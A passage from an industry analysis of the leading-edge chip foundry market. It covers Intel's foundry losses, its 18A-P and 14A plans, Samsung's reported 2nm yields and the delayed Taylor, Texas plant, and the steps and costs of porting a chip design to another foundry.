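| First quarter of 2026 | $5.4 billion | $174 million | $2.4 billion |
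| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.8 billion | $293 million | $2.1 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $411 million | $1.9 billion |

The revenue column includes sales to Intel's other units, as Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) notes. According to *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026), the company removed $6.3 billion in payments between its own units from its third-quarter accounts. About 94% of the division's revenue that quarter therefore came from Intel itself, and the total depends partly on the prices that Intel sets for its own wafers.

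Outside revenue nearly doubled in three quarters, but little of it reflects companies leaving TSMC. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it came from projects for the US government and from Altera, a maker of programmable chips. Altera's orders have counted as outside business since Intel sold a majority stake in the company in 2025. Part of the increase in the third quarter of 2026 came from a one-off customer programme. Outside revenue also includes packaging, so it does not measure sales of leading-edge wafers alone.

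Intel attributed the foundry's smaller losses mainly to better yields, faster production and fuller plants. The loss shrank by only $72 million in the first quarter of 2026, because the company chose to spend more on developing 14A, and then by $348 million and $236 million. Intel also said the foundry bears most of the cost of starting 18A production. This makes the foundry's results look worse, and the product groups' profits better, than if the groups shared that cost.

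Lapedus, in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*, counted ten consecutive quarterly losses for Intel's foundry division through the second quarter of 2026, totaling $28 billion since the start of 2024. The third quarter brought the total to about $30 billion. If the loss kept shrinking by about $290 million a quarter, the average reduction over the last two quarters, the division would break even around the middle of 2028. However, Intel plans to start volume production of 14A that year, and a new process normally loses money at first.

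Hsiao (2026) observed in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that the savings were reaching Intel's products and its foundry business at different speeds. Intel's shares fell by about 22% after the October results, as the company forecast lower fourth-quarter revenue because of weak demand for PCs and an accident at its plant in Israel. It also expected its gross margin to drop from 43% to 37.1%. These figures matter to a designer choosing a foundry for the next ten years, because Intel must be able to keep paying for new processes. Intel had improved its ability to do so by raising $23 billion from a sale of new shares.

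### 18A-P, the version for outside customers

Intel announced 18A-P in 2025 as a faster variant of 18A for a broader set of foundry customers. The first test wafers were already in the plant that spring. Risk production began in June 2026, and in July Intel told investors that it was positioning 18A-P as a competitive node for external customers.

The new version follows the same design rules as 18A, so a layout that is legal in one is legal in the other. Suppliers of ready-made blocks, such as memory interfaces, can update their 18A versions instead of starting again. The transistors behave differently, so engineers still have to check a finished design's timing and power use before moving it. The compatibility helps only with designs made for Intel. A chip laid out for TSMC's N3 or N2 has its power wires at the front, and its designer would have to redo the power wiring for either version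 of 18A.

There are practical reasons to point newcomers to 18A-P. Intel developed 18A largely around the needs of its own processors, and the outside tape-out it expected in early 2025 did not lead to a volume order that it could announce. The design kit for 18A-P reached version 1.0 at the end of 2025, just in time for designers looking for alternatives to TSMC. By the time those designers need wafers in volume, Intel's own newer products should also have moved to 18A-P, and outside customers would benefit from what Intel learns from making them.

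In October, Tan said that two strategically important customers were interested in the process. According to Stan's *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (2026), the first outside customer for the 18A family signed up in November and chose 18A-P.

### 14A and the threat to cancel it

14A is the generation after 18A and the first that Intel planned from the start with outside customers in mind. It replaces 18A's power delivery system, PowerVia, with a new version called PowerDirect. PowerVia brings current up beside the transistor and connects to it from above, while PowerDirect connects straight to the transistor's underside, which shortens the path further and frees more space. Intel has also been preparing with ASML to use High-NA lithography machines, whose wider lens openings let them print finer patterns in a single exposure.

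In July 2025 Intel warned in a stock-market filing that it might pause or abandon 14A and later generations if it could not win a significant outside customer and meet that customer's milestones, because developing the process might not make economic sense. Tan told employees that there would be no more blank cheques, and that Intel would build 14A on confirmed commitments from customers. After years of losses, this reassured some investors. It also made the foundry's sales staff's job harder, because few chip designers would spend years preparing for a process that Intel might cancel for lack of customers.

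Intel resolved the problem in 2026 by becoming the first large customer itself. In April Tan said Intel had placed more of its own future products on 14A, partly to better control its supply while advanced wafers were scarce. In July he said the company had decided during the second quarter to "fully commit" to volume production in 2028. He cited encouraging progress with outside customers and higher demand for Intel's own products, but named no customer. Cancellation is now much less likely than when Intel warned of it, though Intel has not publicly shown that it met the condition it set in 2025.

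Intel has kept to its 14A timetable so far. It gave lead customers an early version of the design kit in the spring of 2025, completed version 0.5 by July 2026 and delivered version 0.9 to some outside customers in October. It plans risk production of its own chips in the second half of 2027. Tan said in May that 14A would arrive at the same time as TSMC's next generation, which fits TSMC's 2028 date for A14, though the matching dates don't show how the two processes will compare on yield or price.

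Intel also says that 14A has better defect density and transistor performance than 18A had at the same stage. This is encouraging, but 18A started poorly, which makes the comparison less meaningful.

The dates for customers' decisions are less certain. In January Tan said he expected "firm supplier decisions" from customers within about a year, from mid-2026 to mid-2027. In April he kept the dates but spoke of "early design commitments". Intel joined Terafab, the Tesla and SpaceX project, that month, but Blackwood found no new outside customer for 14A in volume in the October results. If a designer commits in the first half of 2027 and the move takes three to five years, as TSMC's C.C. Wei has said, it would reach volume between 2030 and 2032, though one that had worked with the early kits could be faster.

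### Intel's own need for the wafers

In 2026 Intel could not make enough server processors to meet demand from AI data centres. In January Tan said he was disappointed by the shortfall. Zinsner said Intel was giving server chips priority in its own plants and using more wafers from outside suppliers for PC processors. This added to the demand on other foundries while Intel was offering itself as an alternative to TSMC, the largest of them.

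The worst shortage was in Xeon 6, Intel's best-selling server processor, which is made on Intel 3 rather than 18A, mainly in Ireland. Kwon names limited Intel 3 capacity and a lack of packaging substrates as the bottlenecks in October. An outside order for 18A wafers in Arizona would not have reduced the supply of Xeon 6, but it would have competed for capacity with Panther Lake, Clearwater Forest and the sold-out Wildcat Lake.

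The overlap grows in 2027, when Intel plans to begin volume production of Diamond Rapids, its next main server processor. Diamond Rapids and Nova Lake, the next PC processor, both use 18A-P, the process that Intel is offering to outside customers.

Intel has a strong financial reason to supply its own products before outside customers. Its data-centre group made an operating profit of $3 billion on revenue of $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Intel earns the profit on the finished product when it turns a wafer into its own server processors, but only a manufacturing fee when it sells the wafer to another designer, and its foundry does not yet make money. Intel expects the market for server processors to grow about fivefold within five years, to more than $200 billion, which would strengthen that incentive. But outside orders would help to pay for 14A and its successors, and would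 keep the plants busy if sales of Intel's own products fell.

Falling PC sales may temporarily ease the competition for 18A capacity between Intel's own chips and those of outside customers. Intel expected PC shipments to drop by about 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027, and PC chips have used most of its 18A wafers. But outside designers cannot use capacity that becomes free at short notice, because their chips will not be ready. The capacity available to them in 2028 and later depends mostly on what Intel builds now.

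Intel has become more willing to invest in capacity. In October 2025 Tan said he would not add more without committed demand from outside, according to The Verge. In January 2026 the company planned to keep spending at or slightly below the 2025 level of $17.7 billion. By July it planned to spend more than $20 billion in 2026, about a third of TSMC's budget, and significantly more in 2027, with most of the money going to its American plants. Intel attributed the increase to strong demand from customers, most of whom were still buying its own processors.

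When Intel makes a chip with 18A or 14A instead of having TSMC make it with N3, it also frees TSMC wafers for other customers. This eases the shortage without Nvidia, Apple or any other designer having to move chips to Intel, even though Intel keeps most of its plants' output.

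## Samsung's 2nm process and its plant in Taylor, Texas

Samsung has made advanced chips for other companies for about twenty years, so unlike Intel it did not have to build a foundry business from almost nothing. In January 2026 Deutsche Bank's analysts thought Samsung had a better chance than Intel of winning orders away from TSMC. That chance depended on the yield of Samsung's 2nm process, which the company does not publish, and on a plant in Taylor, Texas, that had not delivered any chips by early December 2026.

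### Gate-all-around transistors at 3nm

Samsung took the lead in gate-all-around transistors with its 3nm process in June 2022 and held it for more than three years. Samsung calls its version the Multi-Bridge-Channel FET. It said that, compared with its 5nm process, its first 3nm process could cut power use by up to 45%, raise speed by 23% and reduce area by 16%. Its engineers got several years of practice with the new transistor while TSMC was still making FinFETs.

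Few large customers adopted Samsung's 3nm process. TSMC had kept FinFETs for N3, so designers could move to it without also learning a new transistor. The first known buyers of Samsung's 3nm wafers made chips for mining cryptocurrency. Those chips are small and consist of one simple circuit repeated many times, so they suit a process that still has many defects. A phone processor is larger, and a defect is much more likely to ruin it.

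Samsung then kept its own 3nm chip out of its most important product, the Galaxy S25. PhoneArena reports that Samsung had planned to use the Exynos 2500 but had trouble reaching a workable yield, so it put Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite in every S25 phone instead. The Exynos chip first appeared months later in the Galaxy Z Flip 7, a folding phone that sells in smaller numbers. This gave outside designers little reason to risk using the process themselves. Qualcomm and Nvidia had already moved their leading chips from Samsung to TSMC in 2022.

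### SF2 and SF2P

SF2, Samsung's first 2nm-class process, uses the same type of transistor as its 3nm process, so it is a smaller technical step than TSMC's move from N3 to N2. Wccftech reports that SF2 offers 12% more performance and 25% better power efficiency than the 3nm process. Samsung first gave those figures in 2023, when SF2 was still in development. In late 2025, with SF2 in production, Samsung claimed only 5% more performance, 8% better efficiency and 5% less area than its second 3nm version. The lower figures suggest that SF2 is more a refinement of the 3nm process than a new generation. Neither set of figures compares SF2 with TSMC's N2.

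SF2, like TSMC's N2, has its power wires on the front of the chip, so a designer moving from TSMC would avoid the switch to backside power that Intel's 18A requires. Samsung planned to introduce backside power in a later version, SF2Z, in 2027.

The first SF2 product was the Exynos 2600, which Samsung put in some models of the Galaxy S26. *Samsung Exynos 2600 Brings 2nm to Smartphones* (TechInsights, 2026) calls it the first 2nm smartphone processor on the market. TechInsights confirmed the process by taking apart a chip from a Galaxy S26+ (*Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis*, 2026). Earlier generations had everything on a single die, but Samsung left some parts off this one, such as the modem, which is on a separate chip. That made the die smaller, so Samsung's 2nm lead in phones is partly due to choosing a product that suited a new process.

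Korean press reports in 2025 said that SF2P, the improved version of SF2, improved on it by 12% in performance, 25% in power and 8% in area. Samsung had earlier given the same performance and power figures for SF2 over its 3nm process, so the reports may have confused the two comparisons.

Samsung planned to use SF2P, its second-generation 2nm process, first for one of its own phone chips. S&P Global (2026) noted in May that production was expected in the second half of the year. In July Samsung told investors that it had begun mass production on SF2P, according to iNews24. In October it still listed a new mobile chip on that process as a goal for the fourth quarter, Kwon Seo-ah (2026) reported in iNews24's *Samsung expects utilisation at 8nm and below to exceed 100% next year*. These statements can both be right, because a wafer that enters the plant in July comes out in October or later.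 Samsung is due to use a third version, SF2P+, at the Taylor plant. It has delayed the next generation, a 1.4nm process, from 2027 to 2029.

### Reported yields in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all published figures for Samsung's 2nm yield come from the Korean press, which usually cites unnamed people in the industry. Technology sites then repeat the figures in English, often without explaining how the yield was measured.

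In February 2025, press reports put the yield at about 30%. The Seoul newspaper Munhwa then reported 40% to 50%, according to Notebookcheck's *Samsung Foundry 2 nm yields improve remarkably with some major caveats*. In June, the Korean outlet New Daily reported that the Exynos 2600 had entered prototype mass production and that Samsung was aiming for a yield above 50%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Exynos 2600 Reportedly Enters Prototype Mass Production* (2025). New Daily also put the yield in test production earlier that year at about 30%.

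When mass production of the Exynos 2600 began that autumn, Wccftech relayed a yield figure of 50% for the chip. PhoneArena reported that Samsung was confident of reaching a 70% yield on its 2nm process before 2026. Yet in October the Korean outlet DealSite reported that low yields might limit the Exynos 2600 to about 30% of Galaxy S26 phones, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Exynos 2600 May Cover Just 30% of Galaxy S26 Production* (2025). A November report put the 2nm yield at 37%.

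In January 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that internal and external evaluations had found a 2nm yield above 50%, with no critical defects during production of the Exynos 2600. SamMobile (2026), which relayed the report, treated this as an improvement on the 37% figure from November. A rise of at least 13 percentage points in about two months is possible on a new process, but given the 50% figure from the autumn, the sources were more likely counting different things.

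The reports for the rest of 2026 show little clear progress. Early in the year, PhoneArena relayed a Korean report that Samsung was stuck at a 60% yield barrier, a level associated with mass production. In July, Nam (2026) wrote in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* that the market assumed a yield above 60%. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* put the reported yield near 55%, below what Samsung needed to make a profit on advanced processes. None of the three articles linked its figure to a particular chip.

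Nam thought Samsung's choice of 2nm for Tesla's AI5 chip supported the assumption of a yield above 60%. This is weak evidence, because a customer can accept a low yield if the foundry bears the cost of the failed dies, or if it cannot get enough wafers elsewhere. In October, Samsung said it was still working to stabilise the yield. *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2 December 2026) still treated yield as the main condition for winning the work that TSMC could not take.

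### Why the yield figures cannot be compared

Notebookcheck points out that a yield has no meaning without the size of the die. It guessed that the 2025 figures referred to a phone processor of about 150 square millimetres. If that guess is right and fatal flaws fall at random, the formula for Intel's 18A, e^(−DA), gives the defect density (D) behind each reported yield. The same density then gives the yield for dies of other sizes:

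| Yield of a 150 mm² phone chip | Flaws per square centimetre | Yield of a 100 mm² die | Yield of an 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.46 | 63% | 2% |
| 60% | 0.34 | 71% | 7% |
| 70% | 0.24 | 79% | 15% |

The last column is too pessimistic for a real product, because using spare circuits and disabling defective cores would save many of the large dies. But Nvidia and Google can still learn little from the reported yield of an Exynos chip, because their largest dies are several times the size of an Exynos.

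SiliconANGLE's *Tesla signs $16.5B chip manufacturing contract with Samsung* (2025) cited a report that Tesla wanted a yield of 60% to 70%. If Tesla's chip is larger than Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone chip, Samsung would need a lower defect density to reach that yield than it needed for 60% on the Exynos.

The figures also come from different stages of production. A yield from a test run covers a few hundred or a few thousand wafers, often made while engineers are still changing the process. As with 18A, some sources may count all working dies and others only those fit for sale. The reports from 2026 may also mix SF2 with SF2P. Together, the figures support a rise in yield from about 30% in early 2025 to between 50% and 60% in 2026, probably for a phone-sized chip.

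DealSite put the initial output of the Exynos 2600 at about 15,000 wafers. If each die is 150 square millimetres, a wafer holds about 415, so that output would give roughly 3.1 million working chips at a 50% yield and 4.4 million at 70%. Improving yield would therefore increase the supply to customers, just as making more wafers would.

### How the Taylor plant changed from 4nm to 2nm

In November 2021, Samsung chose Taylor, a small city northeast of Austin, as the site of a $17 billion plant that was to make 4nm-class chips. Samsung has made chips in Austin since the 1990s. Construction in Taylor began in 2022, and Samsung planned to open the plant in the second half of 2024, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026).

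The plan grew after Congress passed the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which offered grants to companies that built chip plants in the United States. In April 2024 the government provisionally awarded Samsung up to $6.4 billion towards a campus with two plants, a packaging facility and a research centre. Tom's Hardware puts the reported cost of the full campus at about $44 billion.

Samsung then cut its planned investment by about 16%, to more than $37 billion. The federal grant shrank by about 26%, to a final award of up to $4.745 billion in December 2024. The government pays such grants in stages as the company meets agreed milestones, so Samsung could receive less than the full amount. Texas added about $250 million in September 2025.

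By then the project was well behind schedule. Construction stalled during 2024 and into 2025. Tom's Hardware says reports at the time attributed the delay to a lack of committed customers and to poor yields from the process Samsung had intended to use. SiliconANGLE described the building as about 92% complete in March 2025, apparently without any manufacturing equipment.

Leaving the building empty made some financial sense. Machines are the largest part of a plant's cost, and they lose value once they are in use, whether or not the chips sell. TSMC had also begun making 4nm-class chips in Arizona at the end of 2024, so Samsung would have opened in Texas with a process that American customers could already buy from a more trusted supplier. Samsung decided to equip Taylor for 2nm instead.

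The contract with Tesla in July 2025 gave the plant its first large committed customer. Hutcheson (2025), in *Samsung and Tesla's $16.5B Deal*, called the deal a vote of confidence but warned that it solved a demand problem and did not show that Samsung had overcome its difficulties with advanced processes. In its third-quarter 2025 results statement, Samsung (2025) promised to begin operations at Taylor in 2026 "in a timely manner". It held a ceremony in April 2026 to mark the equipment's arrival.

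### What Taylor had produced by December 2026

Several headlines in 2026 made the plant sound further along than it was. Nam's article in July said that Taylor was entering the "production phase" for Tesla's AI5 chip, but it was based on a tape-out. A Samsung engineer had written on LinkedIn that the design was ready for manufacture and that Taylor would make the chip. The AI5 prototype Elon Musk showed in April carried a marking that pointed to Korea, so it isn't evidence of production in Texas.

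In September, two articles reported in their headlines that production had started: *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) and, two days later, *Samsung's American factory begins making 2nm chips* (CNews, 2026). But according to the CNews summary, trial output was still planned, and later reports contradict both headlines.

At the end of October, Samsung spokesperson Michele Glaze said the first plant would be fully operational by the end of the year. On 9 November, Free Press Journal, citing The Korea Herald, reported that Samsung was still installing equipment and checking its performance, and that trial operations might begin in mid-to-late December. *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) gave the same dates for trial runs across the plant. Engineers could have tested single machines or sent some wafers through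 a few steps in September, which would explain the earlier headlines even if the plant had not made any complete chips.

By 5 December 2026, Samsung had not begun commercial production at Taylor or announced a finished wafer from the plant. EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*, published on 4 December, still described the opening as a plan. Samsung was recruiting engineers for etching, metal wiring and ion implantation (firing charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts), and it needed instructors to train them.

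EconoTimes expects full-scale production in early 2027. That looks early, since a wafer started in late December would not be finished until about the end of March, and Tesla would then have to test the chips before approving volume production. Samsung told investors in October that it would begin mass production of a new product for a large 2nm customer in the second half of 2027. Free Press Journal gives the same period for Tesla's AI6, while Tom's Hardware says the AI6 has slipped by about six months, towards late 2027. Taylor is therefore more likely to produce chips in useful numbers in the second half of 2027 than in the first, about three years after the plant was originally due to open.

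Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins*, relayed a report in September that Samsung's first Taylor plant was fully booked. EconoTimes also says Samsung has assigned all of the plant's planned capacity. A chip designer that chose Samsung at the end of 2026 might have to wait for lines in Korea or for the second Taylor plant. Wang (2026), in *Samsung steps up Taylor Fab 2 preparations as foundry capacity tightens*, reported in August that Samsung had asked equipment suppliers to begin safety paperwork for the second plant, months before construction. Samsung planned trial production there in 2029 and mass production in 2030, by which time TSMC's new N3 plants should have been running for about two years.

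### The foundry division's finances

Samsung reports its foundry's results only as part of Device Solutions, its chip division, which also includes its much larger memory business. Figures for the foundry alone are therefore outside estimates. Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years*, says the foundry had lost billions of dollars every year since 2022 because it could not win enough orders to earn back what it had spent on plants.

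Samsung's foundry results began to improve before the TSMC shortage became public. On its October 2025 call, Samsung reported record foundry orders, including large ones for 2nm, and said that losses had narrowed significantly, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025). iNews24 reported that by July 2026 Samsung's lines for 8nm and newer processes were running at their practical maximum and the company had raised prices. In *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, Wang (2026) expected the whole foundry to approach full use in the second half of the year.

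Samsung's foundry revenue and profitability improved again in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026). Samsung gave no figure for the foundry alone, so the improvement in profitability could mean a smaller loss. It forecast double-digit revenue growth for the fourth quarter. It also expected to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025, though the number of projects does not show how many wafers they will need.

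Much of the recovery came from chips made on Samsung's older 4nm process, with which it has far more experience, including the logic dies for its own stacks of AI memory. EconoTimes reports that the 4nm lines were almost full, and that chips for AI and high-performance computing brought in more than 30% of foundry revenue in 2026, up from just under 20% in 2025. So the AI boom was helping Samsung's foundry well before it was making many 2nm chips for other companies.

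Forecasts of when the foundry would make a profit conflicted. In June Farooqui reported that it was expected to return to profit in the third quarter of 2026, a quarter earlier than previously thought. That month Metro Shinmun's *Samsung Foundry redraws its roadmap to profit* (2026) said the expected date had slipped to 2028 from as early as 2027. Samsung said in July that it could not name a date but thought a profit was possible in the near future. EconoTimes expects "stable profitability" in 2028.

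The forecasts may describe different periods. Full 4nm lines could bring one or two profitable quarters before Taylor opens, and the new plant could then push the division back into loss. Samsung spreads the cost of the Taylor equipment over five years, starting when it delivers the plant's first chips to customers. Every $10 billion of equipment therefore adds $2 billion a year to costs, starting while output is low and yields are still rising.

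### The case that Taylor leaves no room for error

In *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (October 2026), Liang argued that Samsung's chance of closing the gap with TSMC now depended on Taylor. Tesla was waiting for AI5 chips, and possible 2nm orders from Broadcom were also at stake. Liang thought competitive yields and steady output in Texas would decide whether Samsung could turn a few large orders into a wider recovery.

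The state of the plant supports much of this argument. Samsung is starting up a new building with newly hired staff, and SF2P+, the version of 2nm it plans to install there, has no record of volume production elsewhere. Copying even a mature process to a second site takes time, because small differences between machines can lower the yield. Wafers also take so long to make that engineers can complete only two or three batches in sequence, applying the lessons of each to the next, between a trial run in late December and volume production in the second half of 2027. They can learn some things sooner by testing unfinished wafers, but a fault that shows up only in completed chips could use up a large part of the schedule.

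Potential customers would also notice a poor start at Taylor. Samsung had already lost the Galaxy S25's processor business because of problems with its 3nm process, and designers choosing a manufacturer in 2027 for chips due in 2029 or 2030 would see late deliveries from Taylor as a repeat of that failure.

Samsung has more financial room for error. Device Solutions made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, about 99% of the company's total, thanks to record memory prices. Tom's Hardware argues that this support has given the foundry years to fix its yields, which a company with only a foundry business would not have had. Samsung can also develop its 2nm process in Korea while it prepares Taylor, and customers short of TSMC wafers have a reason to be patient. A bad year in Texas would probably not end Samsung's foundry business, but it could delay the next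 large orders until a time when TSMC expects to have more capacity.

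## What it takes to move a chip design to another foundry

A chip designer that cannot get enough wafers from TSMC can port an existing design, which means adapting it to another foundry's process. Lu Dai, a vice president at Qualcomm, said that porting is "not a small job" (Smith, 2026, *Qualcomm's Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide*). He said that many companies hand it to a team in a cheaper country, but that this often saves little time or labour.

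### The design kit and test chips

The designer first signs a confidentiality agreement and obtains the foundry's process design kit. How much design work the kit supports depends on its version, as *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) explains. Versions 0.1 and 0.3 are based on simulations, and only the foundry's closest partners receive them. Version 0.5 includes measurements from early wafers, and ordinary customers usually start real design work with it. Version 1.0 is for production tape-outs.

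Intel gave lead customers version 0.5 of the 18A process design kit in March 2023, almost three years before it launched Panther Lake. A designer that chose Intel in January 2026 could skip part of that wait, because version 1.0 of the 18A-P kit was ready.

Before committing to a full chip, designers often buy wafers with only test circuits on them, to learn how the process behaves and whether important parts of the chip will work on it. Nvidia and Broadcom ran these tests on Intel's 18A process in early 2025. Such tests can last for months, according to Reuters' *Nvidia and Broadcom testing chips on Intel manufacturing process* (2025).

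### Rebuilding the design

The designer then replaces the standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that make up most of the chip. Wong and colleagues say this step causes the most rework, because every later stage depends on the cells' size, speed and power use. A cell library for a process such as TSMC's N2 contains tens of thousands of cells. The largest designers also develop their own cells, which can improve a chip's speed, power use and size by as much as 15%. A designer that changes foundry loses that advantage until it develops new ones.

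Software has made this step much faster at Nvidia. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that porting the company's library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells used to take eight people about ten months, according to PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*. An AI program now does it overnight on a single GPU.

On-chip memory needs similar treatment because each foundry has its own memory cells. In an older port described on SemiWiki, the new process had fewer wiring lines across the memory, so engineers had to change its connections to the surrounding circuits.

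Blocks bought from suppliers can take longer to move. About 20% to 30% of the description of a typical large chip is new work by the designer, and the rest comes from earlier designs or from suppliers. Software can translate a purely digital block for the new process, but the circuits that send signals to memory or to other chips are partly analogue. Engineers often draw these by hand, and a small change in the process can disrupt them. Synopsys' *How AI is Revolutionizing Analog and Digital Node Migrations* describes analogue circuits as a traditional bottleneck in ports, though Synopsys sells tools to speed up the work.

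The supplier also has to qualify its block, which includes guaranteeing that it works on the new process. In March 2025 Reuters reported, based on supplier documents and two unnamed sources, that qualification for 18A was six months behind schedule, so many small and mid-size designers would be unable to produce 18A chips until at least mid-2026. If no supplier offers a block for the new process, the designer has to pay to have one made or build it.

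Once engineers have the cells and blocks, they lay out the chip again. They divide up its area, plan the power wiring, place the cells, distribute the clock signal that synchronizes them, and connect everything. The layout must meet thousands of the foundry's rules, in manuals that can exceed 1,000 pages. If a signal arrives too late, the engineers may have to go back several steps.

Verification, checking that a design works before it is manufactured, can take up to 70% of the effort on a new chip. Moving an existing design to another foundry requires less verification, because the chip's intended behaviour has not changed and engineers can use software to prove that the new circuits match the old description. But they have to repeat every check that depends on the manufacturing process. For example, a chip designed for 0.75 volts may also have to work at 0.675 and 0.825 volts, across a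 range of temperatures, and with transistors that are slightly faster or slower than intended.

### Masks, samples and volume production

Each design needs its own set of masks. Leading-edge chips use more than 60 lithography layers, each with a separate mask, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*. Wong and colleagues put the cost of an advanced set at tens of millions of dollars.

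The first samples typically arrive eight to twelve weeks after tape-out, though Wong and colleagues also give three to four months for manufacturing alone. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, gives about six months for a finished chip. Designers can pay extra to have their wafers processed first. The first version rarely goes into production. A small fault may require new masks for only some of the wiring, but a serious one can require a complete new set and another wait.

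The designer then qualifies the chip by running samples hot for long periods to find early failures and by testing them with circuit boards and software. After that, the foundry raises output to full volume, which C.C. Wei estimates takes one to two years.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design kit | No wait if version 1.0 is ready; 18A took 16 months to get from 0.5 to 1.0 | No public figure |
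| Test chips | Months | No public figure |
| Standard cells | Ten months by hand; overnight with Nvidia's software | 80 person-months by hand |
| Bought-in blocks | No wait if the supplier has qualified them; late blocks delayed 18A customers by six months | No public figure |
| Layout and verification | No public figure for a port | Up to $154 million for verifying a new 2nm chip |
| Masks and first samples | Two to six months for each attempt | Tens of millions of dollars for each full mask set |
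| Heat stress tests | Three to seven days; up to six weeks for cars and aircraft | No public figure |
| Rise to full volume | One to two years | Depends on wafer prices and yield |

The verification figure is an estimate by the consultancy IBS. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* cites it along with $314 million for software, most of which a port avoids. Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges In Scaling Chips To 2nm And Below* says the total from design to working silicon can easily exceed $100 million. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* cites a figure of more than $500 million to design a completely new AI chip. Porting a large AI chip therefore probably costs between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

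Nvidia and Apple can afford to move a design to another foundry. Experienced engineers are harder to find, and those who port an existing chip are not working on the next one. Wong and colleagues say that even a three-month delay to an AI chip can cost billions of dollars.

Estimates of the total time range from two to five years. In the SemiWiki discussion that jiakun0618 started, one participant put the minimum at two to three years from choosing a foundry to needing chips in volume. Wei's figures add up to three to five years. Better design software will shorten the early steps, but not the time wafers spend in the plant. Even if the design work took no time, two rounds of samples and Wei's one to two years for raising output would still take between 16 months and three years.

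### Why 18A requires more work

A designer moving a chip from TSMC's N3 or N2 to Samsung's SF2 has to redo the power wiring but can keep the same general plan for it. Moving to Intel's 18A requires a new plan, because 18A has its power wires on the back of the chip.

Moving the power wires to the back of the chip lets cells sit closer together on the front. Keeping the old spacing would waste much of that benefit, so the designer has to plan the whole layout again. It also has to allow for a chip that is harder to cool and debug.

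The first version of 18A also gave designers less choice of threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Transistors with a low threshold are fast but leak current, while those with a high threshold are slower but save power. Wong and colleagues say that 18A offered four thresholds, compared with six or more in TSMC's recent processes, which made it harder to get the best balance of speed and power in every part of a chip. They say 18A-P fixes this.

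There is no public estimate of how much time backside power adds to a port. The extra work matters less to a designer that already plans to use A16, TSMC's first process with backside power. In January Wei recommended A16 for high-performance chips with complex signal wiring and dense power networks, which describes many AI accelerators. Their designers will have to learn the technique even if they stay with TSMC. However, an A16 layout will not work on 18A.

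### Wei's answer about Intel

On TSMC's earnings call of 15 January 2026, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said that the US president seemed pleased with Intel's progress and had mentioned Nvidia and Apple as possible partners. He asked whether TSMC should worry about losing market share with its main American customers.

Wei said no, arguing that money alone does not make a foundry competitive. Advanced processes have become so complicated, he said, that a customer needs three to five years to reach full volume on a new one. He called Intel a "formidable competitor" and said TSMC did not underestimate Intel's progress, but added that TSMC had faced competition for more than 30 years.

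The steps needed to port a design support Wei's timetable. A designer that TSMC turned away in January 2026 could not get enough chips from Intel that year to ease its shortage meaningfully unless it had started work there long before. Even with a finished 18A design, it would have spent much of the year waiting for samples and testing them.

Large designers plan products years ahead, so a company planning a chip for 2029 has to start early whichever foundry it chooses. Choosing Intel for that chip adds only the time needed to learn an unfamiliar process and replace blocks, which is much less than the full three to five years. The long timetable therefore does not show that the designer will stay with TSMC.

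Because of the delay, if a customer chose Intel in 2026, TSMC might not see the effect on its revenue until 2029 or later. Wei said he was confident that TSMC would grow as estimated, but its long-term forecast ran only to 2029, so TSMC could meet it and still have lost important designs for later years. A customer that left would also need years to come back.

### Apple's A9 in 2015

Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9 processor for the iPhone 6s. Samsung used a 14nm process and TSMC a 16nm one, so Apple had to pay for two physical designs, and the Samsung die was smaller. Tom's Hardware's *iPhone 6s* attributes the use of two foundries mainly to supply. Both processes used FinFETs, which were new to the two companies, and probably neither could have made enough chips alone. The iPhone brought in up to 70% of Apple's revenue, so a shortage would have been very expensive.

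Tom's Hardware found that the two versions of the A9 differed in speed by less than 2% in nearly all its tests. Results for battery life varied more. In early tests by users and reviewers, phones with TSMC chips did 6% to 22% better, while Apple put the real difference at 2% to 3%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Claims TSMC vs Samsung A9 Chip Variants Result in Only 2-3%* (2015). But when Tom's Hardware tested battery life under heavy load, the phone with the Samsung chip lasted 3.5% to 10.8% longer. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, found "no appreciable difference", according to Ars Technica's *Consumer Reports* (2015).

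These results can conflict because chips from the same foundry also vary. Tom's Hardware tested only one phone of each kind. Smith and Ho (2015), in *Analyzing Apple's Statement on TSMC and Samsung A9 SoCs*, explained that such a test could easily compare an unusually good chip with an unusually poor one. They thought Apple's figure was probably about right, since Apple could test many phones. They also pointed out that using a second foundry makes it harder to keep phones consistent, which is one reason designers rarely dual-source processors. Tesla's plan for two versions of its AI5 chip is a recent exception.

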